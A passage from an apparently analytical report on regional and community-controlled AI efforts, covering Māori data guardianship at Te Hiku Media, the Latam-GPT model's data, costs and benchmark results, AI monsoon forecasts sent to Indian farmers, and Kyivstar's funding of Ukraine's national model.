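The best argument for Māori control is that people gave Te Hiku recordings they might not have given anyone else. "No one could've done it except for a Māori organization," said Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project. No rival campaign has tested that claim, and OpenAI got more hours of audio without asking permission. But collecting audio from the web doesn't provide elders' trust or specialists who know which tribe a speaker comes from. The public broadcaster RNZ has also shared recordings with Te Hiku, on condition that nobody reuses them beyond what the two have agreed.

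One drawback of Māori control is that outsiders can't check much. The accuracy figures come from Te Hiku and from NVIDIA, which supplies Te Hiku's hardware. Another drawback is that the data is reused less. By April 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, whereas other researchers were building on WAXAL within months of its release. With permission, though, a Cook Islands researcher started from the te reo data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

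Te Hiku relied on open software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, so critics can fairly ask why it doesn't release its own work in the same way. Te Hiku's stated reasons, given in its licence, are that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology and that large companies would gain most. That is a good reason to keep the data from those companies, but a weaker one for stopping a small Māori firm from using the transcription service to build its own dataset, which the API's terms also prohibit unless Te Hiku makes an exception. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, although people all over the country contributed speech data.

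Control matters most for the interviews with elders, which may contain knowledge that a tribe does not want to make public. The scripted sentences contain no such knowledge, and releasing them would do more good and less harm than releasing the interviews. But people recorded them on the understanding that Te Hiku would guard them, so it could hardly release them without asking those people again.

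### Public money and new partners

The state paid for much of this work. Ka Hao, a government fund for Māori digital technology, supported the first recogniser from 2018. The business and innovation ministry is funding its successor, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020, so that funding should end in 2026 or 2027. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) puts the total funding at $15 million. New Zealand's government lets Te Hiku keep the data closed, whereas Iceland's required open release in return for its money. Keeping publicly funded data closed is easier to defend in New Zealand than it would be elsewhere, given the state's part in suppressing the Māori language.

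Te Hiku bought its main training computer at half price and uses NVIDIA's A100 chips and NeMo software. It therefore depends on a foreign supplier, as nearly every project of this kind does, but buying chips doesn't oblige it to hand over recordings. The reported accuracy of its speech model has changed little. The notes to *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), a December podcast from Something for the People, still put it at over 90%.

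Other Māori projects have adopted guardianship on their own terms. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan led work on a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, made from less than eight hours of recordings. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that he wanted guardianship of the voice to lie outside the university. The Wellington company Catalyst IT donated hosting and computing power for only a year.

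Some Māori bodies work with large companies. In July 2026 Google announced more accurate pronunciation of Māori place names in Google Maps, after working with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the public body that promotes the language, according to *#tereo* (Tukaki, 2026). In November the technologist Amber Craig argued at the Indigenous Tech Summit that data should stay in Māori hands, because the community loses the value of its data when big companies get it, as Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*. Jones and Mahelona have accepted since at least 2022 that they will eventually need such companies if phones are to speak te reo, and they wrote the licence partly to set the terms for working with them.

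## Latin America: the Latam-GPT consortium

Latam-GPT is an open-weight language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, and institutions in many countries supplied text for it. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) started the project in October 2023, presented the model in February 2026 and released the weights on 1 June.

Spanish and Portuguese, unlike Icelandic or Santali, have plenty of text online. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that the project's promoters put Spanish at about 4% of the training data for large models and Portuguese at about 2%. At those shares, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would hold 900 billion tokens in the two languages, three times as many as CENIA added. The case for Latam-GPT therefore rests on a narrower gap in models' knowledge of the region's history, institutions, local usage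 and Indigenous languages.

Omar Florez, who leads the project's pretraining team, explains this gap in the slides *Latam GPT* (2026). A few common words make up most of any large body of text, and most other words are rare. Latin American names and dialect terms are rare in web archives such as Common Crawl, so a model has few examples to learn from.

### What the partners contributed

The number of partners varies by source and date. A case study in *ILIA 2025*, an AI index that CENIA produces with the UN's economic commission for the region, counts more than 40 institutions in 12 countries. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports over 60 institutions by the launch, plus nearly 200 specialists in eight countries. LatamGPT's model card on Hugging Face gives more than 75 institutions and data covering 20 countries, but in October TeleSemana still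 reported about 60 institutions from 15 countries.

Universities, libraries, foundations, civil society groups and government bodies contributed text to Latam-GPT. The contributions include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025). AI News' *Latam GPT the free open source and collaborative AI of Latin America* (2025) gives document counts for some countries.

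| Country | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 685,000 | 26% |
| Mexico | 385,000 | 15% |
| Spain | 325,000 | 12% |
| Colombia | 220,000 | 8% |
| 17 other countries | 1,030,500 | 39% |

Brazil contributes the most documents but is still somewhat underrepresented, because it has about a third of Latin America's people. Spain contributes more documents than Colombia, which is odd for a model meant to be less centred on Europe, especially as Spain spends heavily on its own language resources.

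The project usually reports a total of more than eight terabytes of text. Only about 900 gigabytes of that came through partnerships, according to *ILIA 2025*. The team puts the partners' text at 200 billion tokens, equivalent to 1.3 million 300-page books, and the total, including web text and other sources, at 4.5 trillion tokens. The country figures probably describe only the partners' text, because if 2.6 million documents filled eight terabytes, the average document would be as long as five books.

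CENIA asked institutions for their text and signed agreements with them. Datysoc, a Uruguayan laboratory that works on technology and human rights, gives legal advice. Its head, Patricia Díaz, says the region's copyright laws have few exceptions that would cover training, so training on text without permission is legally uncertain. The team also uses openly licensed databases, and it removes personal details. *ILIA 2025* mentions no payment to contributors. It also gives no contract terms, so it is unclear whether a library could withdraw its text from later versions, as Norwegian newspapers can.

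### How CENIA trained the model

CENIA continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion tokens. The first 240 billion were a general mixture, and the last 60 billion were higher-quality text and questions with answers. CENIA then fine-tuned the model on instructions in Spanish, Portuguese and English. Florez also lists a stage of training on people's preferences, but the model card for the released version does not.

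Partners had supplied 200 billion tokens by 2025. Unless they have since supplied much more, at least a third of the pretraining text came from other sources.

Florez compares this route with training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, as in the SEA-LION estimate, the totals are:

6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²³ for continued pretraining

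6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ from scratch

He estimates that training on 128 NVIDIA H200 chips would take six days and cost $360,000 for the first, and take 39 days and cost $1.2 million for the second. Six days is too optimistic, because each chip would have to run at about twice its top speed for the 16-bit arithmetic normally used in training. At a more typical 40% of top speed, the job would take about four weeks, or 88,000 chip-hours. The $360,000 is more believable, since it works out to about $4 for each of those chip-hours.

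The team trained the model mainly on Amazon's cloud servers, some in the United States. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile is building a computing centre for later versions. The project's Hugging Face page, *LATAM GPT*, describes a model "built entirely in the region", which is hard to reconcile with its use of Meta's base model and Amazon's servers.

Accounts of the budget differ too. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* reports about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. A news agency report in Energy Daily gives the same total but attributes most of it to CAF. *ILIA 2025* puts the investment at close to $3 million, including contributions from other institutions. The highest figure is less than Norway pays in one year for the right to train on its newspapers.

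Further training caused Llama to lose some of what it had already learned. In at least one run, accuracy on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, fell from 73% to 63%. To limit this loss, the team tried smaller adjustments at each training step and "memory replay", which mixes science and mathematics back into the training text. Florez gives no MMLU score for the released model.

### Do general models know less about Latin America?

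In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 Latin American countries and a further set on Spain. They collected Wikipedia articles on each country's culture, and a sociologist helped remove irrelevant categories. A language model then wrote the questions, correct answers and wrong options. One question asks on which day of the month Argentines and their neighbours traditionally eat *ñoquis* (the 29th). The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions asked in Spanish.

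| Model | Latin America | Spain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 78.5 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0 | 86.9 | 4.9 |

All nine models in the study did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America, by 2 to 10 points. The gap is modest, and among the Mistral models it is smaller for larger models. It may be partly because the questions about Spain were easier. But nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, so these questions may miss the local knowledge that models lack most. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored below Mistral Medium on Latin America, so a regional model does not necessarily know the region better.

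Some of the gap comes from outside the model. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) tested three search engines and four AI assistants that search the web (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) on about 1,901 news events. The assistants generally returned a narrower range of news sources than the search engines, and gave local users searching in their own language less domestic news. Training a model on Peruvian library records would do little to change this, because the search system chooses the sources.

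The gap is probably widest in Indigenous languages. In tests by Skorobogat and colleagues, general models did worst on two low-resource translation chains, one of which ran through Quechua and Guarani. But Latam-GPT officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English. Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotion agency, says the aim is to add Indigenous languages gradually. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take "at least a decade".

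### How the released model performs

CENIA released the weights without benchmark scores. Vladimir Araujo, a researcher outside the project who once wrote a paper with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, tested the model and published the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. He used the instruction-following version of Llama as the baseline. All the tests are in Spanish, and higher scores are better.

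| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotions) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | – | 52.0 |

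CENIA made both culture tests. It generated CHOCLO's questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gathered Trueque's from Latin Americans who used a chat site over six months. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

Llama already had most of the lead on CHOCLO that Araujo credits to Latam-GPT's regional text. Llama beat Gemma by 6.3 points without that text, and Latam-GPT beats Gemma by 8.2. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma or Qwen, and larger models can usually store more rare facts. The extra training and fine-tuning account for at most 1.9 points, or about 2,000 more correct answers out of 104,847. That gain is small, though unlikely to be chance with so many questions. On Trueque, the gain is 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and Gemma is far ahead.

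The losses are larger. Araujo suspects that continued pretraining made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier, but he could not check this because CENIA had released only the fine-tuned version. Florez reports a ten-point drop on MMLU, which the team measured itself, and this supports Araujo's explanation.

Forgetting may not explain the whole loss. Meta's instruction training may have been better than CENIA's. The test format may matter too, because MMLU-ProX and MGSM require the model to write its answer in a set form. Latam-GPT lost nothing on HeadQA, where the testing software normally just compares the probabilities of the options. Soon after the release, a user reported on Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page that the model could get stuck repeating a single token. Such a fault would lower scores on written answers even if the model had lost no knowledge.

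The same base model gained much more from adaptation to a small language. Developers in the Basque Country adapted Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, about a seventieth of what CENIA used. *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*, their model card on Hugging Face, reports that the adapted model beat the original "by a large margin" on Basque tests. It came third in a public vote, behind Claude and GPT-4. The developers describe these results as preliminary, but the contrast fits the pattern in SEA-LION, where adaptation helped most in the languages that the base model handled worst.

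### Does a model that ages quickly waste the money?

Critics argue that better models will soon overtake one built on such a small budget. Llama 3.1 70B ranked 6th of 67 models when Meta released it in July 2024, and has since fallen to 180th of 247, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-70B*. Tech Policy Press adds that large companies could cheaply adapt their own products to the region. In an earlier post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo writes that a team adapting an old model inherits its limits, however good the new data are.

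The organisers reply that they are building more than a model. Bove's *Inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, says he is not trying to compete with other initiatives. At the launch, Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, spoke of specialists, infrastructure and networks "that did not exist before". OECD's *Latam‑GPT* (2026) describes the model as one part of a wider effort in data, benchmarks and skills. Florez argues that whoever owns the models will keep the productivity gains, while everyone else will pay rent.

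The benchmarks are the best supported of these lasting benefits, since Araujo could download and use them within weeks. The corpus can outlast the model only if others can use it, and at the June release CENIA had still only promised to publish it "soon". Its value is also uncertain, given how little it raised the CHOCLO score. CENIA could learn more by training a newer model, such as Gemma 4, on the same text and comparing the result with the unmodified version. Araujo suggests also using the corpus for retrieval. This would suit rare facts well and would not cause a model to lose existing knowledge.

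The engineers did learn to run a large training job across many chips, a skill they could apply to any base model. But Brookings warns that many of the region's best researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and nobody has published figures on how many of the project's specialists have stayed.

### Who decides and who uses the model

The countries share data more than decision-making. *ILIA 2025* describes three teams, for data, training and ethics, and a working group on ethical standards led by the researcher Gabriela Arriagada. The people involved come from several countries. Florez is Peruvian, for example, and the legal advice comes from Uruguay. But CENIA coordinates the work, and the case study mentions no board on which governments or contributing institutions vote.

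Brookings calls the design federated because each country can adapt the shared model to its own laws or school curriculum. It contrasts this with SEA-LION, which one state leads and funds. In practice, Latam-GPT's training is centralised too, and the greater difference between the projects is that Latam-GPT lacks a comparable budget.

Pooling computing power would be harder than pooling text. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that Brazil has about nine-tenths of the region's AI chip capacity, and that there has been a call for countries to share the effort. For now the project relies on American companies. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give CENIA $250,000 in cloud credits, valid until February 2027, to help run and develop the model.

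Latam-GPT shows little sign of wide use so far. A few weeks after its release, its Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads, compared with about 1,980 for a much smaller tool from the same team that estimates how predictable a text is. The model's size is one obstacle, because the weights alone need about 140 GB of chip memory, more than most universities or town councils have available.

In 2025 CENIA and its partners in the Chilean government identified 15 municipal projects that used the model "directly or indirectly", and several municipalities were testing it as a way to reduce school dropout and improve health services. Accounts of the project include no results from these trials. The agreement with Microsoft provides for case studies in education, health and public services, but TeleSemana noted in October that the model still had no finished application for companies or the public.

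## India's monsoon: adapting weather models for farmers

Local data can also improve AI models unrelated to language. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start in their area. The researchers behind the forecasts used Indian rainfall records going back to 1901 to correct the output of two existing AI weather models, whereas CENIA retrained a model to make Latam-GPT. The task is very different from Bhashini's, but the weather models fall short for a similar reason, which is that their training data represent local conditions poorly.

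### Why the start of the rains matters

Much of India's farming relies on one rainy season of about four months. A farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) compared crop yields across Indian districts from 1997 to 2022. When the rains came three weeks late, rice yields fell by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. Adjusting for total rainfall did not remove the effect, so the timing itself matters.

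The India Meteorological Department, the government's forecaster, has long predicted when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south. That date is of little use elsewhere because it has little correlation with when the rains start in the rest of the country, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. The department also forecasts the monsoon's advance one to three days ahead, which is too late for farmers to choose a different crop.

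### Why a good global model can miss the onset

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, it predicts the state a short time later, often six hours. Training reduces the average size of

error = x(t + Δt) − N(x(t)),

where x(t) is the actual state of the global atmosphere at time t, Δt is the time step and N is the model. To forecast a month ahead in six-hour steps, the model takes its own predictions as input 119 times, so errors can build up.

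AI weather models are not trained specifically to predict the monsoon's onset date. India covers about 0.6% of the Earth's surface, so a model can do badly there and still have an excellent global average. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) also note in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that most of the models learned rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is too dry over northwestern India and too wet over the southeast. They add that the onset depends on distant sea temperatures, snow cover and soil conditions, which the models represent poorly or leave out.

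### The partnership behind the 2025 forecasts

The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare led the programme. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth says its forecasting group evaluated the models and recruited researchers from IIT Bombay, the Indian Institute of Science and the University of California, Berkeley. They chose NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, and AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Both are freely available. Precision Development, an organisation that sends advice to farmers by phone, helped prepare the forecasts for delivery.

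Farmers in 13 states received weekly text messages giving the probability that the rains would start, up to four weeks ahead. The team sent probabilities rather than advice because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A 30% chance of a false start may be acceptable to a family with a salary, but not to one that lives entirely off its crop.

The forecasts were not very local, since each covered a square of two degrees of latitude and longitude, about 220 km on a side. The messages went to an average of 1.4 million farmers in each of 28 squares.

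### A definition of onset that farmers can use

Aitken and colleagues adapted a rule from agronomy to define when the rains start. The start is the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least the normal amount of rain for that place, provided no ten-day period with less than 5 mm follows within the next 30 days. In focus groups, farmers generally did not regard April and May rain as the monsoon, so the team ignored wet spells that came before the monsoon had reached Kerala.

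Suppose a normal wet spell in one place brings 30 mm. If 35 mm falls from 8 to 12 June but only 3 mm falls from 16 to 25 June, the first spell was a false start, and farmers who sowed then may have lost their seed. If another 40 mm falls from 28 June to 2 July and no dry spell follows, the onset date is 28 June.

This rule suits farmers, but the onset it defines is hard to forecast. To confirm an onset 15 days ahead, a model would have to predict rainfall for 45 days, and no current AI model can do so accurately.

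### Testing seven models on past monsoons

Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's conventional physics-based model, the IFS, against Indian rain-gauge records. Most of the AI models had been trained on weather since 1979, which left only 2019 to 2024 for a fair test, and each place has only one monsoon onset a year. The team therefore added 1965 to 1978 for the models it could run itself, although the starting data for those years are poorer because there were few weather satellites. The team started forecasts twice a week from early May, so that a model could raise false alarms as it would in real use.

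For these tests, the team simplified the rule and defined onset as the first wet spell after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. This removes about 74% of false starts without a check for later dry spells, but it misses unusually early onsets.

The baseline was climatology, a forecast based only on past monsoon onset dates. In the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India, most models' average error was about two days smaller than climatology's for onsets up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as accurate as climatology or worse. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was worse than climatology at that range in every period tested. FuXi and FuXi-S2S sometimes predicted no onset all summer. Probability forecasts were most skilful in the core zone and just to its south and west, and less skilful to the north and east.

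The AI models did not clearly beat the conventional model, the IFS. Over 30 days, the IFS gave more accurate probabilities than NeuralGCM but was worse at separating likely onset dates from unlikely ones. AI models have a practical advantage because they need so little computing that a team can rerun decades of past seasons with the exact version it will use. Computing needs also affected the choice among AI models. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, scored well but took about 100 times as much computing as the others, so the team could not test it on as many years.

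### From two rain forecasts to one probability

Climatology is too easy to beat once the season is under way. If the rains usually start on 15 June and have not come by 30 June, it still implies that they have probably started, though any farmer can see that they haven't. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline, which they call evolving expectations:

P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset so far).

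In one area at about 18°N, past records give a 9% chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June and about a 21.4% chance that it has not started by that date. For a farmer who is still waiting then, the chance that it starts in the coming week is therefore 0.09 / 0.214, or 42%. A forecast is worth sending only if it is more accurate than this estimate.

The team then combined this baseline with the two AI models in a regression that gives a probability for each of the next four weeks and for any later date. In simplified form,

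log [P(week k) / P(after week 4)] = a + b × H + c × G + d × E + further terms,

where H is the evolving expectation (on a log-odds scale), and G and E are the heaviest five-day rainfall that Google's and ECMWF's models predict. The regression learns the weights a, b, c and d from past seasons, separately for each week. A model's rain forecast can therefore count for a lot next week and for little in week four.

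The additional terms include the driest ten days each model predicts and products such as H × G. The products give a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when wet spells usually last, so the historical record partly makes up for the 45-day forecast that the models cannot provide.

The full regression has about 150 weights but was trained on only 800 onsets, from 25 years in 32 squares, and neighbouring squares share much of their weather. It could therefore fit those years closely but predict others poorly. To guard against this, the team predicted each year using weights fitted to the other 24, and also tested the regression on data from 1965 to 1978.

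### Checking that 40% means 40%

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. For the monsoon, the event might be the rains starting in a particular week and place. A single season isn't enough to check whether a model's forecasts are calibrated.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Times the rains started that week | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
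| 40% | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| 70% | 50 | 24 | 48% |

This invented model is overconfident, as NeuralGCM's raw forecasts were. The simplest correction is to tell farmers 48% whenever the model's output is 70%. Fitting the regression's weights makes this kind of correction. The blend's probabilities stayed well calibrated in the years held back for testing.

Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecast that always repeats the historical average is calibrated but tells nobody anything new. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that commit to the right week. It adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the next four weeks and 10% for later, and the rains start in week two:

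0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.46.

A forecast of 20% for every period would score 0.80, so the first forecast is 43% better. If the rains had started in week four, the first forecast would have scored 1.06, worse than the even forecast. A single score depends heavily on when the rains happen to start, so only an average over many forecasts is meaningful.

### How much the blend improved the forecasts

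From 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score for the first week was about 15% better than that of evolving expectations. The advantage shrank in later weeks but lasted four weeks. In the 1965 to 1978 test, it was smaller and lasted three weeks. NeuralGCM alone, even after calibration, did not beat evolving expectations beyond the first week or two. The same AI model did worse without the local correction, which is good evidence that the correction helped. But neither paper compares the blend directly with the IFS, so it is unclear how much better the blend was than the best conventional forecast.

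The 2025 season was a difficult test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. In forecasts that started on 20 May, both AI models predicted the pause. The table shows Masiwal and colleagues' scores for the two models in the core zone that year, before blending. A predicted date too far from the real one counts as a false alarm.

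| | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 15 days ahead** | | | |
| Average error (days) | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Missed onsets | 39.0% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| **16 to 30 days ahead** | | | |
| Average error (days) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| False alarms | 28.6% | 34.0% | 29.9% |
| Missed onsets | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

AIFS was worse than climatology on all three measures at the longer range. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* describes the combined forecast as accurate "up to a month in advance", which overstates its accuracy. The combined forecast's Brier score in 2025 was about 20% better than climatology's, mainly because the year was unusual and climatology did so badly. The combined forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year.

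The first forecast came too late in seven squares, where the rains had already started by the agricultural rule. The programme avoided areas where dry spells often follow the first rains or where onset dates vary widely within a square. That kept unreliable forecasts from farmers, but it may have excluded many who most needed a warning about false starts.

### The Telangana trial

A skilful forecast helps only if farmers can act on it. Burlig and colleagues tested this in 2022 in Telangana, a state in south-central India, but they used a different forecast. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced it with a statistical method based on early signs of the monsoon in climate data. The forecast comes out about 40 days before the rains and gives a range of dates for their arrival across the whole region.

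The team randomly assigned 100 villages to an offer of the forecast, 50 to an offer of insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to neither. It surveyed about 1,240 households and excluded heavily irrigated villages, where the timing of the rains matters less. To measure farmers' expectations, it asked them to spread ten beans over the two-week periods of the local calendar.

The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. It moved farmers' expectations 26% closer to the true date, or by about two and a half days. This was good news for farmers who had expected late rains, and they invested 0.31 standard deviations more in their farms than similar farmers who got no forecast. Those who had expected early rains got bad news and invested slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier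 version of the study, reports that after good news, spending on inputs such as seed and fertiliser rose by 34% and farmers were 16 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop. After bad news, they cultivated 22% less land.

The effects on income were less clear. Farmers who invested more harvested more but did not earn higher profits. Floods hit many of the villages in July, and the results fit the theory better when the researchers left out the flooded farmers. Across all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7% and a broader index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both increases are only just statistically significant. They come from one season in which the monsoon arrived at an average time, so they don't show how farmers would respond to a forecast of very late rains.

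### The benefit of the AI forecasts

The trial shows that farmers act on an accurate forecast from a source they trust. ICRISAT, an agricultural research institute well known in the region, worked with the team, and staff explained the forecast to farmers in person. A text message with weekly probabilities may be easier to ignore or misread. No randomised trial of the AI forecasts appears to have been published.

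Aitken and colleagues argue that such a trial should measure farmers' decisions rather than profits, because a good forecast can lower a farmer's income and still leave them better off. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. A forecast warns of a 50% drought risk in one year out of five and correctly rules out drought in the rest. If the farmer buys insurance only after a warning, average income falls from 90 to 89.7. But the farmer now has some income in a drought, and average well-being, which they measure as the square root of income, rises from 9.0 to 9.3.

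The argument depends on farmers understanding a well-calibrated forecast. Farmers who misread a forecast can also change their decisions, so a trial would need to test comprehension as well as changes in decisions.

Precision Development quotes one of its founders, the economist Michael Kremer, who estimates that the programme probably generates more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government invests. Kremer also helped design the forecasts, so he has a stake in the estimate. A small gain per farmer could produce that ratio. If a bulk text message costs 0.15 rupees and each farmer gets five, delivery costs less than one US cent per farmer, and an average gain of one dollar would be enough, though nobody has measured the actual gain.

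### Data, delivery and the 2026 season

The Meteorological Department and state governments run the rain gauges. The Chicago team used the daily record that the department publishes online, which is based on a fixed network of 1,380 stations. Publishing the record this way is closer to Iceland's open release of language data than to Te Hiku's guardianship. Long records help, but other countries may manage with shorter ones. When Aitken and colleagues gave their historical model fewer years of data, it got worse but the blend hardly changed.

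The researchers posted their 2025 forecasts on Zenodo, a public archive, as they produced them, so anyone can check them against the rainfall. Farmers in each square kept receiving messages until the official forecaster declared that the monsoon covered at least half of it, even if the rains had already started by the agricultural rule. It is unclear whether a group outside government could have texted millions of farmers without official backing. The Gates Foundation, Wellspring Philanthropic Fund, AIM for Scale and the University of Chicago helped pay for the research. Kremer's estimate implies that the government paid for at least part of the programme, but the amount is not public.

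Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reported that the Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026. According to Outlook Business, the model combines conventional models with AI and issues probabilities every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for individual blocks (subdivisions of a district). The agriculture ministry sends the forecasts to farmers through its digital systems. The minister who launched the model put its error at about four days but did not say how far ahead the forecasts were made. An error of that size would be good for a forecast three weeks ahead but poor for one a few days ahead. India has about 7,000 blocks, so most have no station in the fixed network to check forecasts against. It is also unclear how many farmers received the forecasts in 2026.

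That year, the department's separate forecast for Kerala, issued on 15 May, predicted that the monsoon would arrive on 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). The monsoon was about five days late, even after allowing for the four-day margin of error (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Monsoon*). It then stalled in June, and rainfall in central India fell to 62% below normal (Sangomla, 2026, *India’s monsoon has hit a pause*). The stall was a hard test for the new block forecasts, but no scores for them appear to be public. In July, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* still listed weak local advisories among the threats to farmers without irrigation.

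## Who pays for the work and who controls the results

In several of the eight efforts described so far, the body that pays does not control the finished model. The table's headings use "control" instead of "ownership" because some bodies, such as Te Hiku Media, do not claim to own what they hold.

| Effort | Who pays | Who controls the data | Who controls the model | Who can stop or change the work |
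|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | Singapore's government | AI Singapore, which shares much of it | AI Singapore, within the base model's licence | AI Singapore and its funder |
| Iceland | The state, for the data | Nobody exclusively, since most of it is open | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Norway | The state | Publishers and authors | The National Library | The library; publishers can withdraw from future training |
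| India (language) | The state, with Google and foundations | Varies by dataset | The institutes and companies that built each model | The ministry, through funding and computing |
| Africa | Foundations, technology companies and aid agencies | The collecting institutions, under open licences | Whoever trains one | The funders, for future work only |
| New Zealand | The state | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku Media |
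| Latam-GPT | CENIA, a development bank and partners | The contributing institutions | CENIA, within Meta's licence | CENIA |
| India (monsoon) | The state and foundations | The Meteorological Department, which publishes it | Google and ECMWF for the base models, the researchers for the blend | The agriculture ministry |

Whoever trains the model usually controls it, even if someone else paid for the data, as Iceland did. Funders have more power over the next release than over the last one, because they cannot withdraw recordings or weights that are already openly released.

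### Ukraine's model and the company that pays for it

In Ukraine, by contrast, Kyivstar, a private company and the country's largest telecom operator, pays for a national model and then hands it to the state. Deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said the government could not find the money and Kyivstar offered to help, according to dev.ua's *This is a large enough resource for which we have no opportunity*. Dev.ua's *Kyivstar will create a Ukrainian national large-scale language model* reports that Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, called the project an investment in the company's own AI skills.

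Kyivstar and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation signed a memorandum in June 2025. Kyivstar assembles the team, trains the model and covers the costs, while the ministry prepares data, coordinates experts and sets the ethical rules. Bornyakov told NV (2025) that the government would receive full rights to the model after testing and aimed to let anyone download it. Kyivstar can still sell services built on the model, from its own cloud or on a customer's computers, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian answer ChatGPT*.

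This looks like a good deal for a government at war, but it carries a risk before the handover. A memorandum normally records intentions without binding either side, and it is unclear what would happen if Kyivstar stopped paying, or who would pay to retrain the model once the state has it.

The sums are small. Bornyakov put the cost at $1 million to $3 million. dev.ua reports a total of $1.5 million to $8 million, based on an estimate by Dmytro Ovcharenko, chief technology officer of the AI centre that oversees the project. Chips are probably a minor part of the cost. Kyivstar expected to use at least 64 at the peak. At $3 per chip-hour, the rate assumed for AI Singapore, 64 chips would cost about $140,000 a month.

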